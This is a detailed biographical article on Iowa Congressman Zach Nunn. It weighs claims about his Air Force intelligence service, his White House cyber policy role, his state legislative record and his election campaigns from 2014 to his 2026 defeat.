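# Zach Nunn: Air Force intelligence officer, cybersecurity official, Iowa legislator and congressman

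## Air Force reconnaissance and command, from 2003

Zach Nunn is an Iowa Republican who has represented the state's 3rd congressional district, which includes Des Moines and southwest Iowa, since January 2023. He lost his seat on 3 November 2026 to Sarah Trone Garriott, a Democratic state senator and Lutheran minister, and will leave the House on 3 January 2027. The Associated Press, in *Democrat Sarah Trone Garriott wins election to U.S. House in Iowa's 3rd* (2026), called the race just after midnight Eastern time, and Luu (2026), in *Election Results*, reported the same outcome for Iowa Public Radio. Nunn graduated from Drake University in Des Moines in 2002, became an Air Force officer in 2003 and flew on reconnaissance aircraft until 2008. For the next six years he worked mostly on cyber policy and counterintelligence for the military, the intelligence agencies and the White House. He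 returned to Iowa in 2014, won a seat in the Iowa House that November, worked for a cybersecurity start-up, and moved to the Iowa Senate in 2019 and to Congress in 2023. He remained in the military throughout and is now a colonel in the Air Force Reserve.

He could do both because most of that service was part-time. Members of the Air Force's two part-time components, the Air National Guard and the Air Force Reserve, hold civilian jobs, train for some weekends and weeks of the year, and go onto full-time active duty for a limited period when the Air Force calls them up. The Guard also answers to a state governor, who can deploy it in a flood or an epidemic, while the Reserve is wholly federal. Nunn was on active duty until 2008, in the Reserve until 2014, in the Iowa Air National Guard until January 2023, and in the Reserve again since then. These dates come from National Guard Magazine's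 *Additional Duty* (2023), a profile that draws partly on an interview with him and is the fullest account of his service not issued by his office or campaign.

Nunn began his training at Officer Training School in Alabama in 2003. His résumé from about 2015 lists that course, followed in 2004 by a basic course, survival school and 1,128 hours at the Air Force's school for intelligence officers. The 2003 start date has better support than the 2004 date in some biographies, because National Guard Magazine also gives 2003. The later date may have been counted back from his promotion in June 2024, when he spoke of 20 years of service.

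### Aboard the RC-135

Nunn's first assignment was RAF Mildenhall, an American air base in the east of England. Two squadrons there helped crew the RC-135 Rivet Joint, which the Air Force uses to collect signals intelligence (intelligence from intercepted communications and electronic emissions). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rivet Joint*, in the 1990s the 95th Reconnaissance Squadron supplied pilots and navigators, and the 488th Intelligence Squadron supplied the people who worked in the back. Both supported the 55th Wing at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, which operates the aircraft. Nunn probably belonged to the 488th, though he didn't name a squadron on his résumé.

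While at Mildenhall, he also studied for a Master of Studies at Cambridge from 2005 to 2007. Nunn gave the subject as international security, while National Guard Magazine gave it as international relations. LegiList's *Zachary Nunn*, which appears to reprint the official congressional biography, dates the degree to 2007.

A Rivet Joint is a heavily modified C-135 jet with receivers that let its crew detect, identify and locate signals across the electromagnetic spectrum. The crew passes what it finds to commanders and troops in near real time, according to Air Combat Command's *RC-135V/W RIVET JOINT* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why the 'Sun Never Sets' for Airmen Aboard the RC-135* describes where the crew members sit and what they do. Behind the flight deck, three electronic warfare officers detect radars and missile systems. Further back, more than a dozen operators, many of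 them linguists, scan intercepted communications. Analysts oversee the operators and report to a mission supervisor, and an information integration officer coordinates their work with the other forces in the battle.

Nunn held that last job, and he listed a 2006 certificate as an instructor for information integration officers on the Rivet Joint. If a linguist overheard fighters preparing an ambush, the information integration officer would have to get the warning to whoever could use it, on the ground or in another aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Craig Lee, who flew these missions over the Middle East, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a crew might be ready to leave after six hours on station when troops under attack came up on the radio. McCarthy's *Rivet Joint supports customers' ISR needs* describes similar demand around 2009 at the squadron flying Rivet Joints over Afghanistan, where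 ground units competed for the aircraft from day to day.

Nunn deployed three times to Iraq and Afghanistan while on active duty, but no published account dates each deployment. The Office of Rep. Zach Nunn's *Biography* adds reconnaissance flights off the coasts of Russia and China, also without dates. Nunn claimed to have led 80 linguists in tracking more than 250 terrorists, and his own word is the only source for these results. A Rivet Joint aircraft carries about 25 people, so the 80 must have worked across several crews or in a unit on the ground. Much of the evidence is presumably classified, and outsiders can neither confirm the figures nor rule them out.

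### The O'Malley award and the 2,000 insurgents

His campaigns have used the 2007 General Jerome F. O'Malley Award more than any other episode of his service. The award goes each year to the best reconnaissance crew in the Air Force, according to Blake's *Rivet Joint crew earns 2015 General Jerome F. O'Malley Award*, which reports another Offutt crew's win. The Air Force Association, an independent body, gives the award, so it is not a military decoration. It honours a whole crew, which on a Rivet Joint means about two dozen people.

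Mehuron (2007), in *Air Force Association National Convention 2007*, listed that year's winner as the crew of "Crowe 45", from the 55th Wing at Offutt, but did not name the crew members or describe a mission. The same list has separate prizes for the best bomber, airlift and refuelling crews, but later accounts dropped the word "reconnaissance". In *Zach Nunn to Serve Active Duty*, a 2020 release from Nunn's Guard wing, Technical Sergeant Michael J. Kelly called the honour "Best Aircrew" in the Air Force, and Nunn's congressional office has used "Aircrew of the Year".

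Nunn was stationed in England but was very likely on the Nebraska crew that won the award. National Guard Magazine reported that he and the rest of his crew received it, and crews from several bases often flew together. According to U.S. Air Forces in Europe's *Recon crew receives top award*, the 2012 winners came from Offutt in Nebraska, Mildenhall in England, a base in Japan and the Nebraska Air National Guard. Locke's *Rivet Joints gather intelligence for war fighters* describes an Afghanistan flight that combined squadrons from Offutt, Mildenhall and Japan. The award's Offutt label is therefore no reason to doubt him, although a crew list would be better evidence.

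The details of the mission are less certain. National Guard Magazine and Kelly both credited the crew with life-saving support to American special operations troops under heavy fire. The Office of Rep. Zach Nunn's *Nunn Promoted to Colonel in United States Air Force* (2024) places the action in Afghanistan. His campaign site, Zach Nunn for Congress, goes further and says the crew helped special forces against "a stronghold of 2,000 insurgents".

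The figure of more than 2,000 insurgents goes back at least to the résumé, where Nunn claimed "mission command" of a ten-aircraft strike package and wrote that his intelligence alerts had helped special operations troops break the insurgents' stronghold. He listed the O'Malley award separately, but the campaign site connects the two. The figure also appears in *Zach Nunn*, a profile from the Special Operations Association of America, but the wording is nearly identical to the campaign's, so it adds no support. For now the figure is Nunn's own, though it may be right. A better source probably exists. The reasons for a later O'Malley award were obscure until the Omaha World-Herald obtained the wing commander's unclassified nomination letter, according to The War Zone's *Award Reveals USAF Rivet Joint Spied on Iranian Forces During 2016 Hostage*. A similar letter for Crowe 45 could show where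 the crew flew and what it did there.

### Reserve, Guard and a squadron of his own

Nunn left active duty for the Reserve in 2008 and served tours at U.S. Strategic Command and U.S. Cyber Command. In 2014 he joined the Iowa Air National Guard's 132nd Wing in Des Moines. In 2016, when he was a major and a first-term state representative running for re-election, the military called him up for 90 days of duty, first in Maryland and then in South Korea. Radio Iowa described his specialty as cybersecurity and counterintelligence but did not say what the assignment was.

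Nunn commanded the wing's 233rd Intelligence Squadron from 2018 until January 2023. It is the longest command of his career and the best documented, confirmed by both the Guard and its magazine. The unit was part-time, and Nunn told National Guard Magazine that many of his people worked as farmers from spring to fall.

He deployed again in 2019, for Operation Inherent Resolve, the American-led campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Kelly described him as "commanding the 24th Expeditionary Reconnaissance Squadron's airborne missions", which does not necessarily mean he commanded the squadron. His political campaign's statement that he "commanded expeditionary forces" is even less specific.

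The 2019 deployment is also where the accounts of his combat record start to diverge.

| Source | Combat hours | Deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Nunn's résumé, about 2015 | 700 | Three, in the Central Command region |
| Radio Iowa, 2016 | Not given | Three, to Iraq and Afghanistan |
| Kelly, 2020 | Nearly 1,000, all from earlier active duty | Three to Iraq and Afghanistan, then one in 2019 |
| National Guard Magazine, 2023 | Nearly 1,000 | Three, including Inherent Resolve |
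| Office of Rep. Zach Nunn, 2024 | Over 700 | Three, to the Middle East |

Nunn's 2019 deployment was his fourth, since he had already counted three by about 2015, as had Radio Iowa in 2016. NRCC's *Zach Nunn*, a profile from the House Republicans' campaign committee, is consistent with this because it assigns the three to the earlier operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. National Guard Magazine seems to have kept the old total while adding Inherent Resolve, which began only in 2014, six years after he left active duty. National Journal's *Zach Nunn (IA-3)* (2022) also gives three deployments, but it cites his campaign website, so it adds little support for that total.

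Kelly's version of the hours is the weakest. If Nunn had flown nearly 1,000 combat hours before 2008, he would have been unlikely to list 700 on a résumé that doesn't otherwise understate his record. A career total of nearly 1,000 is quite possible, though. A Rivet Joint mission can last 16 hours, so about twenty long flights in 2019 would make up the difference. Nunn also listed over 320 hours as an instructor, which someone may have added to the 700. But his own office was still using "over 700" in 2024, which would be odd if the true number was close to 1,000. "Over 700" is the safer figure, and only his flight records could show whether he flew substantially more.

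### The pandemic, the Air War College and the return to the Reserve

When COVID-19 reached Iowa, hundreds of Guard members went to work at medical centres and food banks. According to National Guard Magazine, Nunn helped run a centre that pooled information to identify which hospitals and patients needed help. He credited the Guard with making Iowa one of the first states to recover, a claim that would be hard to test. His campaign site describes his role more expansively, as "leading COVID-19 recovery efforts".

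On 20 July 2020 Nunn returned to full-time duty for a Blue Horizons Fellowship, which ran until the following spring. He kept his seat in the state Senate. Fellows work for the Air Force's chief of staff on long-range strategic problems and new ways to solve them. Nunn held his fellowship at the Air War College in Alabama, the service's most senior school. Brigadier General Shawn Ford, who led the Iowa Air Guard, told Kelly that Nunn was the first National Guard member to win a place.

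Iowa Air National Guard's *State senator and Iowa Air Guard member Zach Nunn to serve at* adds that he would complete the Air War College during the same year. His campaign site lists an advanced degree from there in strategy and technology innovation. But his congressional biography lists only two master's degrees, from Cambridge and from the Air Command and Staff College, a lower-level school for mid-career officers. He may well have finished the war college course, but the claim that he earned a degree there comes from his campaign.

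Nunn finished his staff college degree sometime between about 2015, when he still listed it as a two-year programme in progress, and December 2022, by which time National Journal listed it as complete. The 2004 date in some accounts cannot be right, because he spent that year on entry-level courses. The degree's subject is listed as joint warfare on his résumé, military operational art and science in National Journal, and cybersecurity on his campaign site.

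In January 2023, the month he entered Congress, Nunn gave up command of the squadron and transferred from the Guard to the Air Force Reserve, with an assignment at the Air War College. He became a colonel on 11 June 2024, at a private ceremony in the U.S. Capitol. Zach Nunn for Congress has since described him as a reservist who "continues to amass combat tours". The most recent combat tour for which a date is given was in 2019.

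## Cyber posts in Washington and a security start-up, 2008 to 2015

When Nunn left active duty in 2008, he took a civilian job at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. He worked there until 2011 and at the White House from 2011 to 2013, according to *Is this Iowa congressman the next House Republican point man on cyber?*, a profile in The Record, a cybersecurity news site. He stayed in the Reserve, and accounts of his life sometimes confuse the two careers. National Guard Magazine, for example, wrongly dates the start of his civilian intelligence career to 2014, when he moved back to Iowa. Drake University (2012) had already described him as a White House cybersecurity official when it announced an alumni award.

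### Counterintelligence at ODNI

Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and blocking other countries' spies. President Clinton created a National Counterintelligence Executive in January 2001 to lead this work across the government, and a 2004 law put that official's office inside ODNI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC)* (2018). The centre that replaced the office in 2014 sets strategy and priorities for the agencies but has no authority to run investigations or operations itself. The office Nunn joined presumably had a similar role and similar limits.

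He worked on cyber there, and The Record called him the senior counterintelligence officer for cyber. Nunn wrote on his résumé that he directed a technical team of 30, worked with 16 agencies and co-wrote the first "Unifying Intelligence Strategy" on cyber threats. The last claim is plausible but hard to check. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar strategy for counterintelligence as a classified document that helps managers across the agencies match resources to priorities.

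Two of his other claims need more caution. Nunn called himself the "1st ever national CI officer", but the national office was about seven years old when he arrived. He most likely meant that he was the first person with his title. He also claimed to have "denied" foreign intelligence services' penetration of critical infrastructure. A coordinating office can help agencies and companies keep intruders out, but foreign hacking was far from under control in those years. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014) cites a security firm's finding that a single Chinese group, apparently linked to the army, had gone after more than 100 targets in the seven years to early 2013.

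### What "Director of Cybersecurity" meant

In 2011 Nunn joined the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy across departments from the White House. He was one of several directors of cyber policy there, so The Record's description, "a director of cyber policy", is the most accurate. Drake University's notice, written while he held the job, gives his title as "Director for Cybersecurity Policy", and his résumé gives almost the same title. The Office of Rep. Zach Nunn uses "Director of Cybersecurity", which could easily be misread to mean that he was in charge of cybersecurity at the White House.

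On the NSC staff, "director" is a working-level rank. *The Purge* (Curlee, 2026), an account by a former acting senior director, explains that senior directors chair the lowest policy committees, where officials from the departments work out options. Those options go to the departments' second-in-commands, then to cabinet members, and finally to the president. Directors handle a portfolio, such as a country or a subject. Most of the staff are career officials on loan from their agencies for a year or two, and under Obama the policy staff peaked at 222. The Belfer Center's *The U.S. National Security Council (NSC)* also describes the junior staff as mostly on loan. Nunn was probably on loan from ODNI, which would explain why his next civilian post was there too.

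The Cybersecurity Coordinator was the senior White House official for cyber, who led the drafting of national strategy and oversaw how agencies carried it out, according to the White House's *Michael Daniel*. Howard Schmidt held the post when Nunn arrived. In May 2012, Security Magazine's *White House Cyber Security Director Retiring* reported that Schmidt was leaving and that Michael Daniel, a budget official with long experience of intelligence spending, would replace him. The Coordinator had two deputies. One was Andy Ozment, the Senior Director for Cybersecurity, whose team covered critical infrastructure, legislation, information sharing and incident response, according to a speaker's biography from USENIX, a computing association.

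Robert Knake was Director for Cyber Security Policy from 2011 to 2015, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, so he held virtually the same title throughout Nunn's time there. Nathaniel Gleicher later held it for nearly three years and reported to Daniel, according to Darrow's *Illumio Taps Former NSC Guru as Strategy Chief* (2016). Grant Schneider held it by September 2016, according to the White House's *Announcing First Federal Chief Information Security Officer* (2016).

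The title therefore means that Nunn was one of several policy officials who divided the cyber portfolio, one or two levels below the Coordinator. It was still a serious job for someone in his early thirties. He gave his civilian grade as GS-15, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, though he did not say when he reached it. Both he and Drake University described him as advising the president, which is true in that the staff's work feeds into what the president sees. He also claimed to have chaired an interagency committee's initiative on best practices for protecting infrastructure. Senior directors normally chaired such committees, but the Belfer Center notes that the committees could have more junior subgroups, and he may well have run one.

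### The 2013 executive order

The best-documented product of the cyber office in Nunn's time is Executive Order 13636, which Obama signed on 12 February 2013. It dealt with critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power grids and banks whose loss would seriously damage the country. The administration began drafting it in 2012, after several broad cybersecurity bills stalled in Congress.

*Executive Order 13636* (2013), published in the Federal Register, gave the Attorney General, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to issue instructions for producing unclassified warnings of threats to specific targets. Homeland Security and the Attorney General then had to set up a process for getting the warnings to those targets quickly. Homeland Security also had to extend a scheme for sharing classified threat data, which had started with defence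 contractors, to every critical sector. Within 150 days it had to list the infrastructure where an attack could be catastrophic, and then tell the owners in confidence that their infrastructure was listed.

The Cybersecurity Framework was the part of the order that lasted. The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, 240 days to publish a draft and a year to finish. NIST was to combine existing standards and good industry practice into a common method for finding and managing cyber risks. Hundreds of organisations took part, and in February 2014 NIST released the first version, which was voluntary for companies.

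It was voluntary mainly because a president cannot use an executive order to give agencies regulatory powers that Congress has withheld, and section 12 of this order disclaimed any attempt to do so. Regulators with existing powers had to check whether their rules were adequate. Elsewhere the government could only offer incentives, and even those were limited, because protecting companies from lawsuits over the information they shared would have required a new law. People also disagreed about whether compulsion would work. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of regulation thought it had succeeded in electricity and finance where voluntary efforts had fallen short, while opponents expected high costs and less innovation. The White House argued on its *Cybersecurity* page that a measure that suits one company might fail in another industry. At the end of 2014 the Congressional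 Research Service found reactions from business largely positive but thought it too early to judge the results.

Nunn claimed a fairly modest role in the order, writing that he "spearheaded outreach to 500+ private partners" and recommended voluntary safeguards. Shawn Ford, then the colonel commanding Nunn's Guard wing, went further and wrote that Nunn "helped author" the order. Ford's claim appears in the 132d Wing's *Letter of Reference for Zach Nunn*, which supported Nunn for a 2016 business award. The letter shares several phrases with the résumé, including the disputed one about 2,000 insurgents, so Ford probably worked from material that Nunn supplied.

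Several other people have a stronger documented claim to the order:

- The Department of Homeland Security's *Andy Ozment* makes Ozment responsible for developing and implementing it.
- FCW's *Federal 100* (2014) credits Daniel with helping to lead it to completion.
- A biography of Knake from C4ISRNET, a defence technology publication, notes that Federal Computer Week called him the "White House's Cyber Wizard" for his work on it.
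- SC Magazine's *2014 Women in IT Security* (2014) describes how Samara Moore, the director for critical infrastructure protection, helped develop it and guide its implementation.

Profiles tend to be generous to their subjects, but none of this rules out a contribution from Nunn. The drafters consulted the private sector, and a director would be a natural choice to handle that. He was probably one member of a team and worked mainly on outreach to companies.

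At least two earlier executive orders dealt with cybersecurity, so his résumé is wrong to call this one the "nation's 1st cybersecurity Executive Order". President Clinton's *Executive Order 13010* (1996), on critical infrastructure, covered computer-based attacks. President George W. Bush's Executive Order 13231, signed in October 2001, was entirely about protecting the information systems behind critical infrastructure, and it also provided for a voluntary partnership with business. The American Presidency Project holds both texts. Ford's version, "the President's 1st Executive Order on cyber safeguards" for critical infrastructure, is easier to defend if it means Obama's first. The order's main novelty was NIST's role, which none of the major bills of the preceding years had proposed.

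Nunn also wrote that he led 12 White House initiatives against distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a site with traffic until it fails. He claimed that this work protected 155 million users and "denied cyber-crime $20 billion", but gave no method for either figure. The second is especially doubtful, too much so to count among his achievements, because the Congressional Research Service found no comprehensive and reliable public estimate of the total cost of cyberattacks, and prevented losses are harder to measure than actual ones.

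### What he took from the White House years

Nunn told The Record in 2024 that officials in this period had thought of state-backed hacking mainly as espionage against defence contractors, and that he had tried to make them see "what the private sector was experiencing on a daily basis". He said that because hostile states were now attacking ordinary companies, the government was "going to have to defend the entire internet" rather than only its own networks and suppliers.

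One of the attacks behind this view hit Saudi Aramco, the Saudi oil company, in August 2012, while he was at the NSC. It compromised 30,000 computers and was apparently meant to stop oil production. Some security officials suspected Iran, though other observers blamed an employee. The Record also mentions North Korea's breach of Sony Pictures, but that happened in late 2014, after he had left the White House, so it can only have confirmed what he already thought. He also recalled watching Chinese firms such as Huawei build the networks that other countries would depend on, which he saw as a route to influence and to American data.

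Nunn concluded that the United States has to impose consequences on attackers, and that it can deter cyberattacks if it uses countermeasures effectively. He has moved somewhat away from the voluntary approach to regulation of 2013. He told The Record he was open to new federal requirements for sectors such as food and water, provided they didn't "crush" small operators with paperwork.

### Checking embassies for foreign spying

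After the NSC, Nunn became chief of operations at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's Center for Security Evaluation, which helps protect American embassies from bugging and other foreign spying. He probably held the job from 2013 to 2014, though no source dates it exactly. The office's *Intelligence Community Directive Number 707* (2008) places the centre under the intelligence director, but National Guard Magazine places Nunn's job at the State Department. The mistake is understandable, because the State Department owns the embassies and the centre exists largely to advise it.

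The risk is greatest during construction, when a foreign service can hide devices in the structure. The United States abandoned a new embassy building in Moscow in 1985 after finding it full of KGB listening devices, according to Nextgov's *ODNI establishes security center for embassies* (2008). Under the 2008 directive, the centre reviews the State Department's security plans before any new embassy or major renovation. It keeps databases of threats and weaknesses and sends staff to major building sites in the most dangerous locations. According to Ford's letter, Nunn did evaluation work in Guangzhou, in southern China.

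Nunn wrote that he ran a $10 million budget and 60 officers in four divisions. A director ranked above him. He also claimed to have led the centre in "certifying $24B+ in construction safeguards to Congress", the most in its 25-year history. But a 1994 State Department manual assigns that certification to the Secretary of State, not the centre. The Secretary had to certify every covered project costing $1 million or more, after consulting the head of intelligence. The centre's role would have been to provide the advice behind that consultation. The $24 billion is probably the combined value of the building projects the centre reviewed, so it would measure how much the State Department was building.

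### Cyber Command and SimSpace

Nunn did one of his Reserve tours at U.S. Cyber Command in Fort Meade, Maryland, which defends military networks and carries out cyber operations against adversaries. He listed himself as deputy chief for advanced systems and as a legislative liaison officer, a job that meant explaining the command's strategy and funding needs to Congress. He also wrote that a four-star general picked him to lead a counterterrorism branch that achieved the capture of eight "high-value targets". His résumé is the only source for this, and any operational records are probably classified. His statement that he "directs DoD's rapid tech acquisition" is too broad for a deputy chief in one command, and the $10 million in industry partnerships he listed beside it suggests a much smaller programme.

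Ford described a different assignment, in which Nunn was a branch chief for counterintelligence operations with the National Security Agency, the signals intelligence agency that shares Fort Meade with Cyber Command. Ford wrote that in this job Nunn stopped a foreign intelligence service's $75 million takeover in a key technology sector. Ford did not name the company or the country.

By about 2015 Nunn was director of business development at SimSpace, a Boston company, while also serving in the Iowa House. According to SimSpace's *Company Story*, its founders were William Hutchison, a former fighter pilot who had held a senior role at Cyber Command, and Lee Rossey of MIT Lincoln Laboratory. SimSpace's *Origin Story* dates the founding to 2015, so Nunn was there almost from the beginning. The company builds cyber ranges, replicas of computer networks where security teams practise against staged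 attacks. Its customers later included Cyber Command, and it took part in the financial industry's "Quantum Dawn" exercises, according to SimSpace's *Battle-Ready Cybersecurity as a Testbed* (2023).

Nunn's job was to find customers, and he reported sales to two of the five largest US financial institutions. He also claimed that he "grew company revenues $15 million in two quarters" and enabled 250% growth, with 45 technical employees, in six months. A company starting from almost nothing can grow that fast, and if the staff grew 250% to reach 45, it would have started at about 13. But he did not say whether the $15 million was money received or contracts signed. A business development director would also share the credit with the founders, whose military and research backgrounds were a large part of SimSpace's appeal to customers.

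## Iowa legislator and candidate for Congress, 2014 to 2026

Nunn could work for SimSpace while serving in the Iowa House because the state's legislature is part-time and usually meets only from January until spring. He had already worked in politics, as a researcher for the British MP Peter Bottomley in 2002 and on the staff of Chuck Grassley, Iowa's senior US senator. Some accounts date the Grassley job to 2004, which is doubtful because Nunn spent that year on Air Force courses.

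He has stood in six general elections and won the first five.

| Year | Office | Democratic opponent | Nunn's votes | Opponent's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Iowa House | Joe Riding (incumbent) | 7,323 (56.0%) | 5,733 (44.0%) |
| 2016 | Iowa House | Joe Riding | 11,442 (62.0%) | 6,999 (38.0%) |
| 2018 | Iowa Senate | Dan Nieland | 16,988 (57.0%) | 12,830 (43.0%) |
| 2022 | US House | Cindy Axne (incumbent) | 156,262 (50.3%) | 154,117 (49.6%) |
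| 2024 | US House | Lanon Baccam | 213,625 (51.8%) | 197,777 (47.9%) |
| 2026 | US House | Sarah Trone Garriott | 163,687 (46.2%) | 189,435 (53.5%) |

### Eight years in the legislature

Nunn's first seat, in the Iowa House, covered suburbs east of Des Moines. House Republicans made him an assistant majority leader, a junior leadership post, in his first year. Riding, whom he had unseated in 2014, ran again in 2016 and lost by much more, even though Nunn was away on military duty for part of that year. In 2018 Nunn won the state Senate seat that Chaz Allen, a Democrat, was leaving. His margin was 14 points, although it was a good year for Democrats nationally.

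Democrats controlled the state Senate during his first two years, so House Republicans had to bargain over most bills. Republicans held both chambers and the governorship from January 2017, and he cast his most consequential votes after that, including one for a 2018 law that banned most abortions once a doctor could detect cardiac activity, at about six weeks. A state judge struck the law down in January 2019, but his vote became an issue in his campaigns for Congress.

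Nunn has advertised his work on taxes more boldly than any other part of his state record. He claims to have helped pass the largest tax cuts in Iowa's history "three times over", most likely meaning the laws of 2018, 2021 and 2022. He was in the House for the first and the Senate for the other two, in the majority party each time, and almost certainly voted for all three.

The 2018 law cut the top rate of state income tax from 8.98% to 8.53%, with a further cut to 6.5% if state revenue reached certain targets. Governor Kim Reynolds called it the largest income tax cut in the state's history, and estimates put its cost at about $2 billion over six years. The 2021 law removed the revenue targets, so the further cut would begin in 2023 regardless of revenue. It also started to phase out the inheritance tax and moved the cost of local mental health services from county property taxes to the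 state. The 2022 law replaced the graduated rates with a flat 3.9% by 2026 and exempted retirement income. Its eventual cost was nearly $2 billion a year. Supporters expected lower rates to attract workers and businesses, while Democrats objected that the highest earners would gain the most.

Nunn's description therefore fits two of the three laws. The 2018 cut was a record by the governor's account, and the 2022 cut was much larger. But the 2021 law mostly guaranteed cuts legislators had already approved in 2018, so calling it a third record counts some of the same money twice. "Helped pass" is fair for someone who voted for a bill, though it leaves open whether he helped write it.

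### Beating Cindy Axne in 2022

In July 2021 Nunn announced that he would challenge Cindy Axne, the only Democrat in Iowa's congressional delegation, who had narrowly won the 3rd district in 2018 and 2020. Iowa redrew its districts that autumn. A nonpartisan agency draws the state's maps and legislators vote on them, so Nunn, as a state senator, could vote on the boundaries of the district he hoped to represent. Senate Republicans rejected the agency's first plan, and nearly all senators voted for the second.

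The new 3rd district still included Des Moines but added nine counties and became more rural. It also became more conservative, though probably by less than it appears from the map. Donald Trump and Joe Biden had almost tied in 2020 within both the old and new boundaries.

Nunn won the June 2022 primary with 30,500 votes, or 66%, against 8,996 for Nicole Hasso and 6,802 for Gary Leffler. Nikki Haley, the former ambassador to the United Nations, and Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas endorsed him during the campaign. Trump endorsed him in July, a month after the primary.

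Abortion was one of Nunn's main disputes with Axne, especially after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it that June. In a televised primary debate, Nunn and his rivals had all raised their hands when a moderator asked whether all abortions should be illegal, and Democrats used the footage against him. Nunn said he supported exceptions for rape, incest and the life of the mother. The 2018 law supports his claim because it contained such exceptions, though it was still a strict ban. He has also opposed a federal ban and said states should decide.

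Axne had voted for the 2021 infrastructure law, which Nunn said contained far too much waste. Nunn emphasised the failure of security in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He dismissed the House committee investigating the attack as an effort by Nancy Pelosi, then the Speaker, to find someone to "hang a noose around".

The Des Moines Register's Iowa Poll in July found that voters preferred Republicans in all of the state's four districts except the 3rd. Nunn won by 2,145 votes out of nearly 311,000. The margin was small enough that the new boundaries, the usual midterm swing against the president's party, or many other factors could have decided the race.

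### Re-election in 2024

In 2024 Nunn ran against Lanon Baccam, an Army veteran who served in Afghanistan and a former official at the US Department of Agriculture. Iowa Public Radio's *Zach Nunn and Lanon Baccam cover abortion, rural health care* (2024) describes their October debate, which also covered security at the southern border. The last Iowa Poll before the election found that voters in the district preferred the Democrat by 48% to 41%. Nunn won by almost four points, so the poll was off by about 11 points on the margin.

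Trump probably helped Nunn win re-election in 2024. Belin (2024), in *Overachievers and underachievers in Iowa's 2024 races for Congress*, noted that Trump outpolled Kamala Harris in all four Iowa districts and that this helped the Republican incumbents keep their seats. Few Iowa candidates now win where the other party has a big lead at the top of the ballot, and this pattern hurt Nunn in 2026.

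### The case for each candidate in 2026

Reynolds announced in April 2025 that she would not run again, and on 2 May Nunn ruled out a campaign for governor. He ran for a third term in the House instead, with Trump's endorsement and no primary opponent. Sarah Trone Garriott, a state senator since 2021, was also unopposed in the Democratic primary after Jennifer Konfrst, a former leader of the Iowa House Democrats, withdrew and endorsed her.

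Nunn began with more money, but his opponent overtook him, raising about $4.2 million to his $2 million between mid-May and mid-October 2026. That brought her total to $8.1 million and his to $6.1 million. A Republican firm's March poll of only 400 people had Nunn ahead by six points. By October, the main election forecasters all rated her the slight or clear favourite.

Both candidates campaigned on the tax and spending law known as the "Big Beautiful Bill", which Nunn had voted for in 2025. In Luu's *3rd District candidates make 'Big Beautiful Bill' a key part* (2026), Nunn promoted its tax cuts and rural health funding, while Trone Garriott argued that his vote was leaving Iowans with fewer options for care. The law created a $50 billion fund for rural health care but cut Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, by far more. Many rural hospitals depend on Medicaid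 payments.

Nunn and Trone Garriott were closer on cancer, which is unusually common in Iowa. *Iowa cancer crisis shows health care gap between Nunn, Trone Garriott*, an article on the Sarah for Iowa campaign site, reports that both promised to strengthen treatment and prevention, though it contrasts their views of the federal government's role in health care.

Nunn supported Trump's decision to go to war with Iran and accepted the argument that Iran's nuclear programme justified it, but in April 2026 he added that the war should not go on endlessly. In June he voted against a resolution to limit the president's power to continue the war without Congress, but on 15 September he broke with his party and voted for such limits. Luu (2026), in *Nunn, Miller-Meeks break with party on Trump's war powers in Iran*, pointed out that he and Mariannette Miller-Meeks, the other Iowa Republican who did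 so, both faced competitive races. The election may well have influenced him, but the vote was also consistent with what he had said in April, as the war had continued for months since then.

Trone Garriott attacked the war mainly for its cost. At an event with Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, she argued that a country that could spend a billion dollars a day on it could "keep the clinic in Ottumwa open", according to Iowa Starting Line, a left-leaning news site. She also blamed the war for a jump in diesel and fertiliser prices just before spring planting.

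Nunn and Trone Garriott also both campaigned against corruption by calling for a ban on stock trading by members of Congress, according to Luu's *3rd District candidates tap into voter frustration with anti-corruption pitches* (2026). Trone Garriott linked corruption to the cost of living, while Nunn said he was responding to a frustration that crossed party lines. She presented herself as an outsider to Washington, and the Associated Press reported that she also wanted term limits and to require lawmakers to take part in town halls.

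Nunn's supporters in business backed his reelection because of his record in office. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), in *U.S. Chamber Endorses Rep. Zach Nunn for Iowa’s Third District*, praised him as an advocate of policies that help companies grow and hire. He had also introduced bills with Democrats, including one against scams that target older people.

### The only debate

Nunn and Trone Garriott argued for weeks over dates and were the last candidates in Iowa's congressional races to schedule a debate. They debated once, on the Des Moines television station KCCI on 27 October, a week before the election. The main subjects were the Iran war, healthcare and affordability (Luu, 2026).

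Their voting records also took up much of the evening, including votes on transgender issues. Nunn's advertisements had attacked Trone Garriott's positions on medical treatment for gender dysphoria, and he had criticised her support for a bill to expand sex education. Gerald Ott, a retired teacher who had voted for her, defended her in *Thoughts about the debate in Iowa's third Congressional district* (2026). He wrote that she wanted parents and doctors, not legislators, to decide on children's care, and wanted state legislatures to stop deciding who could compete in sports.

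Ott also thought it unfair to compare the two voting records, because Nunn was in the majority in Washington and Trone Garriott was in a small minority in the Iowa Senate. His objection is reasonable for bills that failed, since a minority senator can rarely pass anything. But a vote still shows what a legislator supports, and Trone Garriott's side was using Nunn's health care votes in the same way. Ott thought Nunn's support for Trump outweighed any bipartisan work Nunn had done.

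### How he lost

Trone Garriott won by about 25,700 votes, or seven points, in near-complete returns. Iowa certified its congressional results on 24 November, and the final count may differ slightly from the figures in the table.

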